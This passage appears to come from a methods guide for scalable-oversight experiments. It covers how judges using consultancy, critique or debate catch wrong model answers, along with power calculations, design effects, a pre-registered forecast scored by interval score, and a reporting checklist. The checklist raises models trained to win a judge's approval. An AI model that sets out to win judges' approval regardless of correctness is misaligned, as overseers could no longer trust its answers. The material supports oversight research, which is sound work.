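| Open consultancy | measured | measured | Independent criticism adds something to the model's own case |

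On the balanced test, answer-or-defer scores no better than the judge alone because it catches only 10% of wrong answers. At the natural error rate, however, it is the strongest of the three calculated baselines.

Suppose that judges with a critique accept 90% of right answers and catch 30% of wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy is 60%, five points above that of the judge alone. But at the natural error rate their accuracy is 78%, lower than if they accepted every answer the model gave. Per 100 answers, they catch four more errors than the answer-or-defer strategy, but they also reject eight right answers that it would accept. Using the critique this way is worthwhile if missing an error is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right answer.

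The critique also uses more computation than open consultancy, because a second model has to read the answer, and any second opinion might produce the same gain. The model judges therefore also try *double consultancy*, in which two separate consultants each give a one-sided argument. Recchia and colleagues cite a team that trained models to debate and found that a form of double consultancy was its strongest baseline. Elasky and colleagues got a different result when two consultants each defended their own answer. Macro-F1 rose from 69.5 to 71.7 with the larger judge, which could be chance, and fell from 69.4 to 63.8 with the smaller one.

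### How many judgments?

Suppose that judges in the hardest band score 55% with open consultancy and 60% with a critique. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition (or *arm*) needs

*n* = 7.85 × [0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40] / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 independent judgments

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the chosen error risks. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number.

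Ten verdicts on the same answer aren't independent, because some answers fool almost everyone. If *m* people judge each answer and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the experimenter has to multiply the sample by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.1:

| Judgments per answer | Design effect | Judgments per arm | Different answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
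| 3 | 1.2 | 1,836 | 612 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2,907 | 291 |

The illustration uses ten judges per question in each arm because hard questions with certain answers are scarcer than judges. Even so, it needs 291 questions, and all 110 of Yao and colleagues' problems would supply little more than a third of them. The two arms need about 5,800 judgments, or 40 from each of the 145 people. At 15 minutes per judgment, that is 1,450 hours of work.

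Judging the same answers in both arms may reduce the number of judgments needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because differences in difficulty that affect both models then cancel out. If the correlation arises only because some answers are easier to judge under both protocols, about 1,380 judgments per arm are enough. If it arises because critiques help with some answers and hurt with others, nothing cancels out and all 2,907 are needed. The experimenter can't know in advance which is the case, so the illustration uses the larger number.

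Other kinds of clustering can have a larger effect. In one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. Proofs from the same paper, or forecasts about the same election, need the same adjustment. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can use simulation to estimate the necessary sample size when the same questions are hard for both models being compared.

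Asking a model judge the same question again adds much less information than asking it a new one. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from each of seven models. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a model's verdicts on the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The illustration therefore takes one verdict per answer from each model judge and includes more answers instead.

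Most studies with human judges have been far smaller than this design. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and found 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. It included 448 debates and about 340 consultancies, the latter estimated from the average number per participant. The table compares it with other studies. The last column gives a rough calculation of the detectable difference for each human study. It ignores clustering, and accounting for that would make the differences larger.

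| Study | Judgments in the two arms | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate and consultancy | 92 and 80 people | 21 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 154 and 96 | 15 points |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 448 and about 340 | 10 points |
| Elasky and colleagues, model judges, two code pairings | up to 976 problems, each judged in both arms | 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1 |
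| The illustration | 2,907 and 2,907 | 5 points |

Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a "medium" effect. When accuracy is near 50%, a medium effect means that the average accuracies of the conditions have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which is much larger than most protocol effects found so far. Small studies can still find real effects, but their statistically significant estimates will tend to be too large.

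The illustration is large but not out of reach. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers gave about 5,000 answers, each after about 20 minutes of research.

### Registering a forecast

The four difficulty bands and four overseen models make 16 combinations. The experimenter fits the curve to the nine that exclude both the hardest band and the strongest model. Of the other seven, three pair the hardest band with a weaker model, three pair the strongest model with an easier band, and one pairs the hardest band with the strongest model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) similarly predicts new models' results separately for tasks where some of their answers are already known and for tasks held out completely. Scoring the three groups separately would show whether a failed forecast was due to the harder questions, the stronger model, or the combination.

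Collecting enough human judgments to fit this curve would cost too much. With 600 judgments per arm in each of the nine combinations, or 10,800 in total, the predicted gain in the final combination would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, even if the trend were a straight line. Including error in the final measurement, an 80% interval would extend 6.4 points either way. If the forecast were a six-point gain, the interval would run from about zero to about 12 points.

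The experimenter therefore uses model judges' results for the curve, while people test the main claim directly on the strongest model's answers in the hardest band. Elasky and colleagues' comparisons had standard errors of about 1.5 points with up to 976 problems. With that precision in each of the nine combinations, and 291 answers in the last, the 80% interval for a model judge would extend about four points either way. A forecast gain of six points, for example, would have an interval from about 2 to 10. The experimenter publishes the dated forecast, the analysis code and the rules for excluding data before anyone runs the strongest model.

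The *interval score* rewards narrow intervals that contain the result. For an 80% interval, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside, and lower is better. If the measured gain is 3 points, the forecast of 2 to 10 scores 8. A simple baseline forecast might assume the same gain as in the hardest combination already tested, say 9 points with an interval from 5 to 13. It would score 8 + 10 × 2 = 28, because the result is 2 points below the interval.

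The experimenter also states in advance what each result will mean:

- **The main claim** succeeds if the 95% interval for the gain among human judges is entirely above zero. It fails if the interval is entirely below five points. With this sample the interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so a measured gain between 1.5 and 3.5 points leaves the question open.
- **The forecast** fails if it scores worse than the rival across the seven held-out combinations, or if fewer than four of the seven results fall inside their 80% intervals. With accurate and independent intervals, that few would fall inside only about 3% of the time.
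- **The experiment itself** fails if the null test finds a difference that chance can't easily explain, or if judges with a correct solution do no better. The experimenter then draws no conclusion about either protocol.

### A reporting checklist

A report on an oversight experiment should include:

- the claim, the smallest gain worth having, and the date of registration
- the source of every answer key, how often checks found it wrong, and which questions the models could have seen
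- who calibrated the difficulty, whether they solved the questions or checked answers, and which items link them to the judges
- each judge's unaided ability, and what the judge could see
- whether the experimenter assigned wrong answers or the model chose them, and whether anyone trained or selected the model to win the judge's approval
- the share of right answers accepted and of wrong answers caught, for each band, model and kind of judge
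- accuracy at both the balanced and the natural error rate, beside all four baselines
- the number of answers, judges and judgments, with standard errors that allow for clustering
- the full prompts and instructions, and the results of the null test and positive control
- the forecast, its interval and its score, including the combinations where it failed
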